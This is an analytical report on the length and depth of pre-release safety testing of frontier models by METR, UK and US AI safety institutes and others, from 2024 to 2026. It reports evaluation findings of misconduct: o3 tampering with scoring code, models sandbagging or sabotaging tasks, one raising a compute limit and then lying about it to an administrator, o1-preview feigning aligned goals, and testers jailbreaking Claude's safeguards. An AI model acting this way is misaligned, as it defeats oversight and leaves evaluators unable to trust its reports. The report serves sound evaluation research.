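Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June by the mother of a 24-year-old web developer, repeats the charge against Altman in stronger terms, alleging that OpenAI compressed "months of safety testing into a single week". The Post's sources had described a compressed schedule but did not say that the Preparedness tests should have taken months. As evidence, the lawyers quote an employee's admission about the after-party, but this is the same remark that the Post's anonymous source made in 2024,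 so the complaint does not separately confirm how long the testing took.

More days for the Preparedness tests would probably not have prevented the harm in these cases, because none of the framework's four categories covered emotional dependence or conversations about suicide. Carrier's lawyers write that ChatGPT kept answering her daughter appropriately through 2024, and they blame later changes to the product, including the sycophantic update of April 2025. OpenAI had seen a hint of the problem during early testing, when some users spoke to GPT-4o as if they had formed a bond with it. One said, "This is our last day together." The company judged these cases harmless but wrote that it needed to study how such attachments develop over longer periods.

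## Other launches of 2024: from no outside access to several weeks

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the British government had been trying for six months to test new models before release, mostly without success. By December, UK AISI and its American counterpart had jointly tested two major models before launch, and METR was again working regularly with developers. Outside testing became more common over the year. How long each test lasted is harder to establish, but the few dates and comments that testers published suggest the tests were short.

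### UK AISI's difficult start

In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta agreed that government agencies would test their next-generation models before and after deployment, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. By February 2024, the companies wanted UK AISI to speed up its testing and to tell them how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Gale (2024) in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*.

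That spring, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared any model with UK AISI before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model on the market, without giving UK AISI any time to test it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to follow American rules. People at other companies worried about leaks of trade secrets and delays to their launches.

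UK AISI's account is consistent with Politico's. Its *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, says the institute had tested one frontier model before deployment. If Politico was right, that model must have come from Google DeepMind. The first results UK AISI published came from April tests of models that were already public.

The Center for AI Safety saw the episode as a strong sign that companies would not keep safety commitments that conflicted with their business interests. Some of the newsletter's readers doubted that the companies had broken any promise, because nobody could find the text of an agreement. None of the companies seems to have denied to Politico that it had agreed to something, but a verbal agreement without details is hard to enforce. There were also practical difficulties, since UK AISI was only a few months old and a company can't easily schedule a test of unknown length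 before a launch. But Google DeepMind had overcome these difficulties, and Anthropic did so within months.

Anthropic released the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024. According to Anthropic's model card, quoted in a forum post called *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, UK AISI had tested a near-final version and shared its results with the US institute. METR had also initially studied the model's autonomous abilities. The post criticised UK AISI's access as probably very shallow. Anthropic had described its techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal, which suggested that UK AISI had to test a model that could refuse its requests. This is inferred from what Anthropic left out, but if it is correct, the institute's results probably understated what a determined user could get from the model.

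### Gemini 1.5 Pro

Google reported a longer period of outside testing for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In a passage that miclchen quotes, the company wrote that outside groups had black-box access to a February 2024 checkpoint "for a number of weeks", meaning they could send prompts and read the answers but couldn't examine the model's inner workings. They could also turn the safety filters down or off, according to the forum post on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

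Google described its programme again a year later, in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). A small set of independent groups ran structured evaluations, explored the model's behaviour and did open-ended red teaming. Google reserved this testing for its most capable models, especially those that greatly improved on earlier ones.

The outside groups had access for "a number of weeks", but some of those weeks may have come after the launch. Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro on 15 February, at first as a preview for a limited group of developers and business customers. A February checkpoint was at most two weeks old by then, so unless "a number of weeks" meant two, the groups were still testing when the first customers got the model. They may have finished before Google opened it to more people later that spring.

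### METR's two weeks with o1-preview and o1-mini

The best-documented outside test of the year is METR's evaluation of o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, OpenAI's first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. OpenAI released both on 12 September 2024. The *o1 system card* says when METR received each version and that METR tested until 9 September.

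| Version | METR's first access | Days until testing ended | Days until release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of o1-preview | 26 August | 14 | 17 |
| o1-mini | 28 August | 12 | 15 |
| o1-preview | 3 September | 6 | 9 |

The last column shows the access window, and the column before it shows an upper limit on METR's active testing time with each version. The six days for the later version of o1-preview included a weekend.

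METR tested the models as agents, in a program that let them use tools and work through a task step by step, as ARC's had for GPT-4. The models had to complete a varied set of multi-step tasks from start to finish in virtual computer environments. METR also gave them seven tasks meant to capture some of the hardest parts of current AI research.

With METR's basic agent program, both models struggled to use tools and respond to feedback, and o1-preview did worse than models that were already public. But both seemed better than public models at writing code in one step, making sensible plans and suggesting corrections. METR's researchers adapted the program to these strengths, for example by having it choose among several options at each step. With these changes, o1-preview performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model METR had tested. The same changes had smaller and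 mixed effects on other models, so they probably removed an obstacle specific to o1-preview rather than just making the tasks easier.

The adapted agent made significant progress on two of the seven AI research tasks. It performed somewhat worse than the best public model, but slow connections to o1-preview made the comparison imprecise.

METR concluded that neither model exceeded the best public model, but said it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". The models' reasoning and planning looked strong, small changes to the agent program had brought large gains, and many of the remaining failures seemed fixable. METR thought only a small proportion of o1-preview's failures reflected fundamental limits.

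Even with a ready-made set of tasks, testers need time to adapt their agent program to a new model. Without that work, METR would have concluded that o1-preview was worse than its public competitors. After a few days of work on the agent program, o1-preview matched the best of them. Nobody knows how much another month would have added, but METR had probably not reached the limit, since a METR researcher later noted that other developers' agent programs had substantially improved o1-preview's coding after its release.

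However, more time alone would not have been enough to set an upper limit on a model's abilities. Prompting can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because nobody can try every prompt. Evaluators can get closer to a limit with an advantage that later users lack, such as a model that doesn't refuse or permission to fine-tune it. METR believed that a small amount of fine-tuning, or more computing power while the model was answering, would have improved the results.

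Other outsiders had longer with the o1 models. Red teamers used successive versions from early August to mid-September, which gave them five to six weeks before the launch. GPT-4o's red teamers had about ten weeks before its launch, but much of their work concerned speech, and o1-preview handled only text. Apollo Research, one of the outside testers, found that o1-preview sometimes pretended to share its developer's goals when this would help it get deployed. Apollo had strongly nudged the model to pursue a goal of its own, and did not think the model could cause a catastrophe by scheming.

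OpenAI's own tests show how much a model can change just before release. The company ran its Preparedness tests on a near-final version of o1-preview. With 12 attempts at each hacking puzzle, that version solved 26.7% of puzzles at high-school level and 2.5% at professional level, while the final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%. Neither solved any at college level, and OpenAI kept the model's cybersecurity rating at low, which seems reasonable. But testers who had only the earlier version would have underestimated the released model's hacking ability.

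### The joint American and British tests

On 29 August 2024, while METR was testing the o1 models, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, later CAISI) announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute. US AISI planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

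The agreements were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, and NIST's announcement mentions no minimum length of access. Both agreements survived the change of government and, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), were still running on updated terms in May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI joined the testing programme.

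The two institutes used their new access to test an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and the full version of o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests, and they gave the developers initial findings before the launches. The results became public 28 days after Sonnet's launch and 13 days after o1's.

The main scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The figures in brackets are for the best older model in each comparison.

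| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US AISI) | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Improving machine-learning models, where 100% is the best human result (US AISI) | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering (UK AISI) | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning (UK AISI) | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Neither model was a dramatic advance on these tests, though o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no other model had. In biology, where only US AISI published its findings, both models performed about as well as older ones on most questions. The upgraded Sonnet beat human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when US AISI gave it specialised software tools.

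The scores are rough. The upgraded Sonnet scored 57% on the machine-learning tasks in October, but in the December comparison the best of the older models, which included Sonnet, scored only 49%. o1's success rate on UK AISI's "apprentice" hacking tasks is 36% in NIST's summary but 46% in the institutes' technical report.

The institutes tested the safeguards only for Sonnet. US AISI got past them in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks, and UK AISI could also routinely circumvent them. Anthropic had the institutes' initial findings before the launch and released the model anyway. The institutes had no power to stop a release. They noted that other companies' safeguards had similar weaknesses, and warned that their results did not indicate whether either model was safe to release.

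US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote in their technical report on Sonnet that they had tested it during "a limited period of access", but neither institute gave the number of days. They expected users to find further ways to improve the model's performance and get past its safeguards, and said that longer tests with more resources could reach more robust conclusions. They planned more extensive tests after the release.

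In its account of its first year, UK AISI called rigorous testing on tight timelines a key challenge. It said its standard tests, which combined automated tasks with some expert red teaming and elicitation work, took one to two weeks. Full red teaming and studies of how much a model helps people with a harmful task could take several weeks. The methods the institutes listed for Sonnet look most like the standard tests, so one to two weeks is a reasonable guess for the active testing time.

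Another problem with the o1 test was that US AISI and UK AISI (2024) received an early version, which often made mistakes when calling tools and formatting its output. Staff first ran their tests on practice tasks, corrected the faults they found, and ran the full set. Some faults remained, so they went back to the practice tasks and then ran the full set again. Such repairs take time from a short access window, and these may not have fully worked, which could explain why o1 scored so far below an older model on software engineering.

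The version of o1 that the institutes tested also lacked some safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public release. It is less clear whether the tested version of Sonnet differed from the released one. The institutes called it a pre-deployment version and warned that an updated one might give different results, but they also identified it as the version that Anthropic sold.

METR tested both models too. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* confirms that METR independently assessed the upgraded Sonnet. For o1, METR tested an earlier checkpoint, not the released version. Transformer reported that, according to an OpenAI employee, even the benchmark scores OpenAI published for o1 did not come from the final model. It is therefore unknown how long the final version of o1 was tested, but METR and the two government institutes did not test it before release.

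### More tests, but few days for each

The public record for these launches is uneven, and the figures measure different things.

| Launch in 2024 | Outside tester | Time | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February | Groups that Google did not name | "A number of weeks" | Length of access, possibly including time after the first preview |
| Claude 3, March | UK AISI | None | Access window |
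| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June | UK AISI and METR | Unknown | Not applicable |
| o1-preview, September | OpenAI's outside red teamers | Five to six weeks | Access window for successive versions |
| o1-preview, September | METR | 9 days, with up to 6 days of testing | Access window and active testing time for the later version |
| o1-mini, September | METR | 15 days, with up to 12 days of testing | Access window and active testing time |
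| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October | US AISI and UK AISI | "A limited period" | Access before release |
| o1, December | US AISI and UK AISI | "A limited period" | Access before release |

The increase in outside testing is well supported. By May 2024, UK AISI had tested one model before its release, and its account of its first year describes "several" such tests. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reported a larger total in November, but that total includes models that were already public. There may also have been tests with no public record, since UK AISI says it can't release all its results because they often contain sensitive material.

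There is less evidence that these tests were short. METR's dates cover only one launch, and the two government institutes complained of limited time but didn't say how much they had. Still, METR and both institutes said that their results might understate what the models could do, and METR's experience with o1-preview shows that a few days could change a result substantially. The US government was promoting these tests at the time, so its support was enough to get evaluators access but not much time.

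Google's "number of weeks" is the main exception among the organised outside evaluations. It is weaker evidence than METR's dates because Google gave no start or end date and did not name the testers, who might have remembered the schedule differently.

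## January to April 2025: GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and the report of days

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving safety testers just days with its new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The belief that testing time collapsed in 2025 comes largely from this report, but testing times for that spring's launches were more mixed. METR, which had at most six days with the later version of o1-preview in September 2024, got a week with GPT-4.5 in February and about three weeks with o3 before its release in April. Government testing continued after the change of administration in Washington in January, and US AISI had early access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3.

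### GPT-4.5: seven days with an earlier checkpoint

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest language model, as a research preview on 27 February 2025. In the system card, OpenAI (2025) reported that METR had access to an earlier checkpoint for seven days, so METR could have actively tested it for at most that long. OpenAI did not say how long before the launch this access ended, so the time from METR's first access to the launch may have been longer than seven days.

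METR ran what OpenAI described as quick experiments on GPT-4.5, using tasks in AI research and autonomous work. It used an agent program optimised for o1, which may have led it to underestimate what GPT-4.5 could do, since adapting such a program had considerably changed its results for o1-preview. METR estimated GPT-4.5's "time horizon" at around 30 minutes, meaning it would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long.

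OpenAI also shared some of its internal results with METR and explained them. METR's scores seemed consistent with these results and put the model between GPT-4o and o1. METR thought checking a developer's own results was a promising approach. It lets an outside evaluator learn more in a week, although OpenAI chose which results to share here.

OpenAI's own red teaming of GPT-4.5 involved less new human work than it had for GPT-4o. The company prioritised prompts that red teamers had already written for two recent products, o3-mini and deep research. GPT-4.5 gave unsafe answers to 49% of the o3-mini prompts and 54% of the deep research prompts. These scores support OpenAI's explanation that its models still did badly enough on the prompts for the results to be informative. Old attacks are a good check for known weaknesses, but they are less likely to reveal those that only the new model has.

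OpenAI argued that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, because it did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the dangerous-capability evaluations. That argument makes lighter testing easier to defend. The company also ran a final set of automated tests on the version it launched, but did not say how long they took.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet: a week that probably came after the launch

Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet three days earlier, on 24 February. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, US AISI and UK AISI tested the model before its release, and Anthropic drew on their analysis when deciding what level of safeguards the model needed. The company did not publish how long the two institutes had access.

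METR appears to have done most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about a week, but probably after the release, so that week should not count as pre-release testing time without further evidence. In its system card, Anthropic credited the two government institutes with testing before deployment, but mentioned METR only as an organisation that had received Anthropic's capabilities report for feedback. METR published its own report on 4 April, 39 days after the launch, according to METR's *Evaluation reports*. The late publication proves little by itself, because METR's report on o1 also came out eight weeks after that model's launch, even though METR had tested a pre-release checkpoint.

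Anthropic's own tests covered six checkpoints: an early one with little tuning, two versions trained to help with any request, two candidates for release, and the final model. Anthropic called this a new approach. Testing early versions let its staff adapt the evaluations to the model's "extended thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Staff generally repeated the tests on each checkpoint and reported the highest scores from any of the six to the company's leaders.

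The main exception was a set of trials in which people attempted tasks related to weapons development with the model's help. Anthropic did not repeat these on the final model. Instead, it checked that the final model's scores on automated tests fell within the range of scores for the checkpoint used in the trials. This is a reasonable substitute if the automated tests measure the same abilities, but it could miss a change that only shows up when people work with the model.

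Anthropic gave no dates for any of this, but the training data sets a rough limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet learned from internet text up to November 2024, so its main training run can't have ended before that month unless Anthropic added the latest text during post-training. If it didn't, at most 115 days passed between the end of that run and the model's release, compared with at least 195 for GPT-4.

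### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a model card after 22 days

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free to everyone on 25 March 2025, according to *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline compiled by the campaign group PauseAI. Google published nothing about safety testing that day. Its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the company considered the release experimental. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that Google had tested the model internally before the release and that a model card was "forthcoming".

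Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the model became publicly available. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that an AI governance expert called the card "meager". The first version didn't mention outside testers. According to PauseAI, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" on 28 April, without naming them.

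In April, Google did not answer Fortune's questions about whether UK AISI had been among them. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking a 2024 promise to disclose whether governments were involved in testing its models. Google DeepMind responded that UK AISI and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). The company gave no date, so the institute could have had several weeks with the model before 25 March or no time at all.

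The label "experimental" also makes the testing window harder to define. On 16 April, Google offered essentially the same model as a "preview". Treating that as the release date adds 22 days to every tester's access window, even though the public was already using the model. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish exact testing timelines.

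Other companies also published little that spring. Nolan found Meta's model card for Llama 4 about as brief as Google's. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model a frontier model.

### What the Financial Times' sources saw

Eight people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate OpenAI's models, with fewer resources and less time to reduce the risks than before, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The sources blamed competition from companies such as Meta, Google and xAI. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reported that OpenAI hoped to release o3 as early as the following week, which left testers less than a week for their checks.

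These people knew about different things. One was involved in testing o3, and so could judge the pace of that work at first hand, and said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." Another was the GPT-4 tester who recalled dangerous abilities coming to light after two months. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff objected to testing checkpoints. Steven Adler and Daniel Kokotajlo, two former OpenAI researchers, criticised the company under their own names, but both had left before the final tests of o3.

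Other outlets simplified the story. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, wrote that OpenAI used to allow months for safety testing and now gave just days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* applied "just days" to o3's testers in general, which can't be right, because METR had about three weeks.

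The comparison with GPT-4 also mixes two measures. GPT-4's six months covered a whole programme of testing and retraining, in which each outside expert worked for 10 to 40 hours, while the "days" refer to how long some testers had with a new model. Someone testing o3 full-time for five days could also put in 40 hours, but would not have the GPT-4 experts' chance to test the model again after retraining.

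The headline also leaves out the short tests of 2024. OpenAI's preparedness team had one week to test GPT-4o, and METR had no more than six days with the later version of o1-preview, so "less than a week" is a small reduction or none at all. The report is good evidence that some testers were rushed in the spring of 2025, but weak evidence that this was new.

The complaint about thoroughness is more serious, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with GPT-4. With 12 attempts at each hacking puzzle, o3 solved 59% of those at professional level, while o1-preview had solved 7.3% seven months earlier. The sets of puzzles may have differed somewhat, but this could hardly explain the gap. A week was probably enough to establish that GPT-4o was poor at hacking. A model that solves most professional-level puzzles needs more careful study, so the same testing window can become less adequate with each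 new model.

### Did automation make up for lost time?

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are", according to Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*.

OpenAI had automated a good deal of its testing. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, a smaller model released at the same time, the company wrote that it had run tests throughout training and finished with an automated round on the launch candidates. A computer can put thousands of prompts to a model overnight, so some kinds of testing that had taken much longer in 2022 could be done in a week in 2025.

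People still have to interpret the scores. Because o3 could search the web, it might find the answers to a published test instead of solving the problems, which would inflate its score. OpenAI had to identify the tests in which this could have happened. For its hacking puzzles, it plotted only the results obtained without web access, because some solutions were online. Automated tests also cannot replace trials with human participants, such as those Anthropic ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

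Automation may also better explain how OpenAI coped with shorter schedules than why they became shorter. In a 2026 memo, Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, attributed shorter release cycles to much faster model training, writing that the cycles had "come down greatly in turn", according to the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. The memo concerns a later period, however.

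### Were the checkpoints close enough?

The former staff member called it bad practice to release a different model from the one evaluated. According to The Decoder, OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes the company's phrase as "near final".

Testing checkpoints can make sense because outsiders who have to wait for the finished model can start only a few days before the launch, unless the developer delays it. Unhurried tests of a slightly older version may reveal more than rushed tests of the final one. This approach works if the results are well below the danger threshold, because a modest improvement in the final model then wouldn't change the conclusion. It works less well for a model close to the threshold.

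OpenAI partly met the objection with o3. It gave outside assessors early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates, and included the candidates in its own last round of automated tests. In a test on creating biological threats, the launch candidates refused every operational planning step, while versions trained only to be helpful answered some of them. OpenAI would not have learned of these refusals by testing only the helpful-only versions. However, OpenAI described METR's work as an evaluation of earlier checkpoints, and UK AISI tested an early version of the safeguards, so the objection applies more strongly to the outside tests than to OpenAI's own.

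OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing scores for both the checkpoints METR used and the released models. It had done something similar for o1-preview, whose final version was better at hacking than the near-final one. Anthropic also found that some of its six checkpoints of Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in biology and others in hacking or autonomous work. Those six included early and specially trained versions, so two checkpoints from the last weeks of development would probably have been more alike.

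The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs a set of visual reasoning puzzles, found that the released o3 did significantly worse on them than a preview version from December 2024, The Decoder reported. Nobody has shown that METR or the other safety testers used that preview, so the result doesn't refute OpenAI's claim about its checkpoints. It does show that "o3" could refer to models with different abilities. The change was in the safer direction, because tests of the preview would have overestimated the released model's abilities.

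### How fully did OpenAI test for catastrophic risks?

OpenAI also insisted that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. The system card for o3 and o4-mini reports many such tests. It was the first under a new version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had revised the day before the launch. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither model had reached the "High" threshold for biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

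For its cybersecurity tests, OpenAI built an imitation of a small online retailer's computer network and told the models to steal sensitive data from it. Neither o3 nor o4-mini succeeded in 30 unaided attempts, or when given a rough plan of the attack. Both succeeded fairly reliably when the testers gave them part of the solution code. Pattern Labs, an outside company since renamed Irregular, gave o3 a separate set of hacking challenges. It solved 16 of the 19 easy ones, 7 of the 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that the model would be of only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

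The biology results left much less room for error. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, an ability that would have put them over the High threshold. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, o3 and o4-mini scored above the 80th percentile of experts with doctorates, but below the experts' consensus answers. On written questions about faulty laboratory procedures, only the helpful-only version of o3 with web access beat the median expert.

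These results make Adler's criticism more important. OpenAI had committed to testing customised versions of its models, because an attacker might fine-tune a model to do harm, such as by making a virus more transmissible. Adler told the Financial Times that the public deserved to know if the company was not keeping this commitment. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had done such testing only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for one biological task, but the model tested was GPT-4o.

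OpenAI did some extra training to produce the helpful-only versions used in the o3 tests. Testing these versions is weaker than the test Adler had in mind, because the training removes refusals without teaching the model anything new about viruses. The Decoder noted that no common standard required fine-tuning, and OpenAI said it followed best practices and documented its methods openly. The system card supports OpenAI's claim that it tested for catastrophic risks across several areas, but "thoroughly" is hard to justify for biology, where the models were close to the threshold and OpenAI reported no test of the strongest form of customisation. OpenAI also warned that its results were a lower bound on what the models could do.

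### METR's three weeks with o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, five days after the Financial Times report. By then, METR had finished one of its longer evaluations of an unreleased model. OpenAI wrote in the system card that METR's work had spanned 15 days, while The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* described it as lasting three weeks.

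Three weeks contain 15 working days, so the two figures may describe the same period, or METR may have had access for three weeks and tested for 15 days. Either way, METR had more time than it had for the later version of o1-preview. The increase is smaller if one includes the early version of o1-preview, which METR received 17 days before the launch and could test for up to 14 days.

METR estimated time horizons of about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. Both exceeded those of other public models and METR's projections from past trends. METR used an updated set of tasks for these estimates, so they are not directly comparable with the 30 minutes for GPT-4.5.

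METR also found that o3 cheated in roughly 1% of all attempts, or 1–2% according to The Decoder, by trying to get a high score without doing the work. It cheated much more often on some tasks. When METR asked it to make a piece of code for graphics chips run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by replacing the timing functions so that its code appeared to run almost instantly. In another case, it found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated and submitted that as its own.

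METR counted successful cheating as failure when it calculated the time horizon. If nobody had checked the attempts, an automated test could have recorded the cheating as excellent results. This is the best argument against shortening a testing window through automation, because someone may need to spend an afternoon reading what the model did to check a very high score.

o3's cheating led METR to ask whether the model might also hide its abilities on purpose, which testers call "sandbagging". METR saw no sign of this in the model's outputs, but sandbagging might not have been visible there. METR thought that detecting it reliably would probably require analyzing the model's internal reasoning. More days spent studying the same outputs would not have settled the question.

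Apollo Research found some evidence that the concern was realistic. It strongly nudged o3 and o4-mini to pursue a goal, as it had with o1-preview. Both schemed less often than o1 in these tests, but they sometimes deliberately underperformed or sabotaged tasks when this served the goal and they could plausibly deny it. In one test, Apollo gave a model 100 credits of computing power and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original amount. In another, o3 promised not to use a certain tool and used it anyway.

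Apollo thought neither model was likely to cause catastrophic harm through scheming, but warned of smaller harms, such as a model misleading a programmer about a mistake. OpenAI did not report how long Apollo had for this work.

METR did not consider its results a sign of significant catastrophic risk, but it attached strong caveats. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had done the evaluation "in a relatively short time" with simple agent programs, and expected that more elicitation would produce better scores. It had three weeks, the longest period anyone has documented for a formal outside evaluation of o3. METR also wrote that testing capabilities before deployment was not enough by itself to manage the risks.

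### How one launch could take days and weeks

The Financial Times' sources and METR were probably both right about o3. METR's three weeks of testing must have begun by about 26 March, at least two weeks before the newspaper published its report, so METR can't have been one of the testers given less than a week.

Some outsiders may have had far longer. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that researchers could help with "public safety testing" of o3 from that day, according to a live blog by the programmer Simon Willison. Anyone admitted immediately would have had access for 117 days before release, starting with a much earlier version, although OpenAI may have needed time to admit people.

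| Testers of o3 | Time | What it probably measures |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited in December 2024 | Up to 117 days | Access window, starting with an early version |
| METR, in The Decoder's account | Three weeks | Access window or active testing time, on earlier checkpoints |
| METR, in OpenAI's account | 15 days | Active testing time, on earlier checkpoints |
| Some of the testers in the Financial Times report | Less than a week | Access window, version unknown |
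| Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, US AISI and UK AISI | Not published | Unknown |

The figures most likely differ so much because the testers worked on different versions. OpenAI could give METR an earlier checkpoint in March, while testers of a launch candidate, or of the safeguards around it, could start only once OpenAI had built them. With a mid-April launch, they might well have had only days. The sources may also have partly meant other recent models, since they complained about OpenAI's latest releases in general, and METR's week with GPT-4.5 fits their description well.

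If this explanation is correct, OpenAI gave some outside testers more time in April 2025 than in September 2024, but gave others very little time with a version close to the one it released.

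## From GPT-5 to the models of 2026: four weeks, one week, three days

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, less than four months after the Financial Times reported that the company's testers were getting just days. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July, four weeks before launch. Every later access window with known dates was shorter. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

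### METR's four weeks with GPT-5

METR spent three weeks testing gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before it answers. It gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also gives the testing period as three weeks, and Lucas Sato of METR mentioned the 1 August report in a comment on the forum LessWrong. The date of 10 July comes second-hand from miclchen's summary of METR's timeline.

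METR had already spent about three weeks on o3, so its active testing time hardly grew with GPT-5. The bigger change was that OpenAI gave METR access to the reasoning traces, the text a model writes while it works out an answer, for some of the GPT-5 tests. METR had lacked this access when it looked for sandbagging in o3.

METR used a monitor based on o4-mini to search 789 runs for signs of sandbagging and found no clear evidence of it. METR staff who read some of the traces saw that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run it correctly identified the METR task it was working on, though in others it guessed the wrong test or the wrong organisation. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the automated review of GPT-5's reasoning also detected many cases of cheating. A tester who saw only the final answers could have missed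 much of this.

METR also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about things an outsider can't find out by testing. OpenAI answered that it had not artificially suppressed any relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said it knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results, and no prompts or internal tools that would drastically improve the model's performance. The reliability of these answers depends on OpenAI's candour and its knowledge of its own model, but they addressed possibilities that METR could otherwise only have guessed at, such as a secret technique that made the model far more capable.

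METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be able to:

- speed up the work of AI researchers more than tenfold
- seriously mislead researchers about its abilities, or sabotage the development of later models
- acquire resources and keep itself running outside human control, which METR calls rogue replication.

METR expected these conclusions to hold even after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. It estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about two and a quarter hours, with a range of 65 minutes to four and a half hours, compared with an hour and a half for o3. That was in line with the long-term trend and seemed far below what any of the three dangers would require. METR also found at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed because of real limits in its abilities, so the tests were still hard enough to be informative.

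METR said the background information from OpenAI had made it much more confident in this evaluation than in its earlier pre-release ones. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, who credited "increased access (plus improved evals science)" for a more meaningful evaluation and did not mention extra time. OpenAI reviewed METR's public report before publication. Sato said METR had removed details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the reasoning traces, and some context about the interim report, but that none of these cuts affected the conclusions or the tone.

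Two weaknesses remained. METR had taken no rigorous precautions against sandbagging, so a capable enough model could have undermined the tests, although METR thought GPT-5 was very unlikely to do so without being caught. The tests also came too late. The three dangers could arise before a public launch, while OpenAI's staff used the model internally or if somebody stole it. METR pointed out that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed when it got access on 10 July. It therefore wanted developers to make such assessments before or during training, with a margin for further progress.

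### More hours in less time

OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers on GPT-5, an average of about 12 hours each. For GPT-4, the figures in the Financial Times imply between 500 and 2,000 hours by about 50 experts over six months. The comparison is rough because the two groups did different work, but OpenAI got at least two and a half times as many hours of outside work for GPT-5, so a shorter testing period doesn't have to mean fewer hours.

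OpenAI published how long several of these groups spent testing. Microsoft's red team, which had more than 70 experts, spent several weeks on a series of checkpoints. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so its team isn't fully independent. Two outside groups spent two weeks on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for the model in a web page or email. They reported 47 findings, ten of them notable, and OpenAI made some fixes before the launch.

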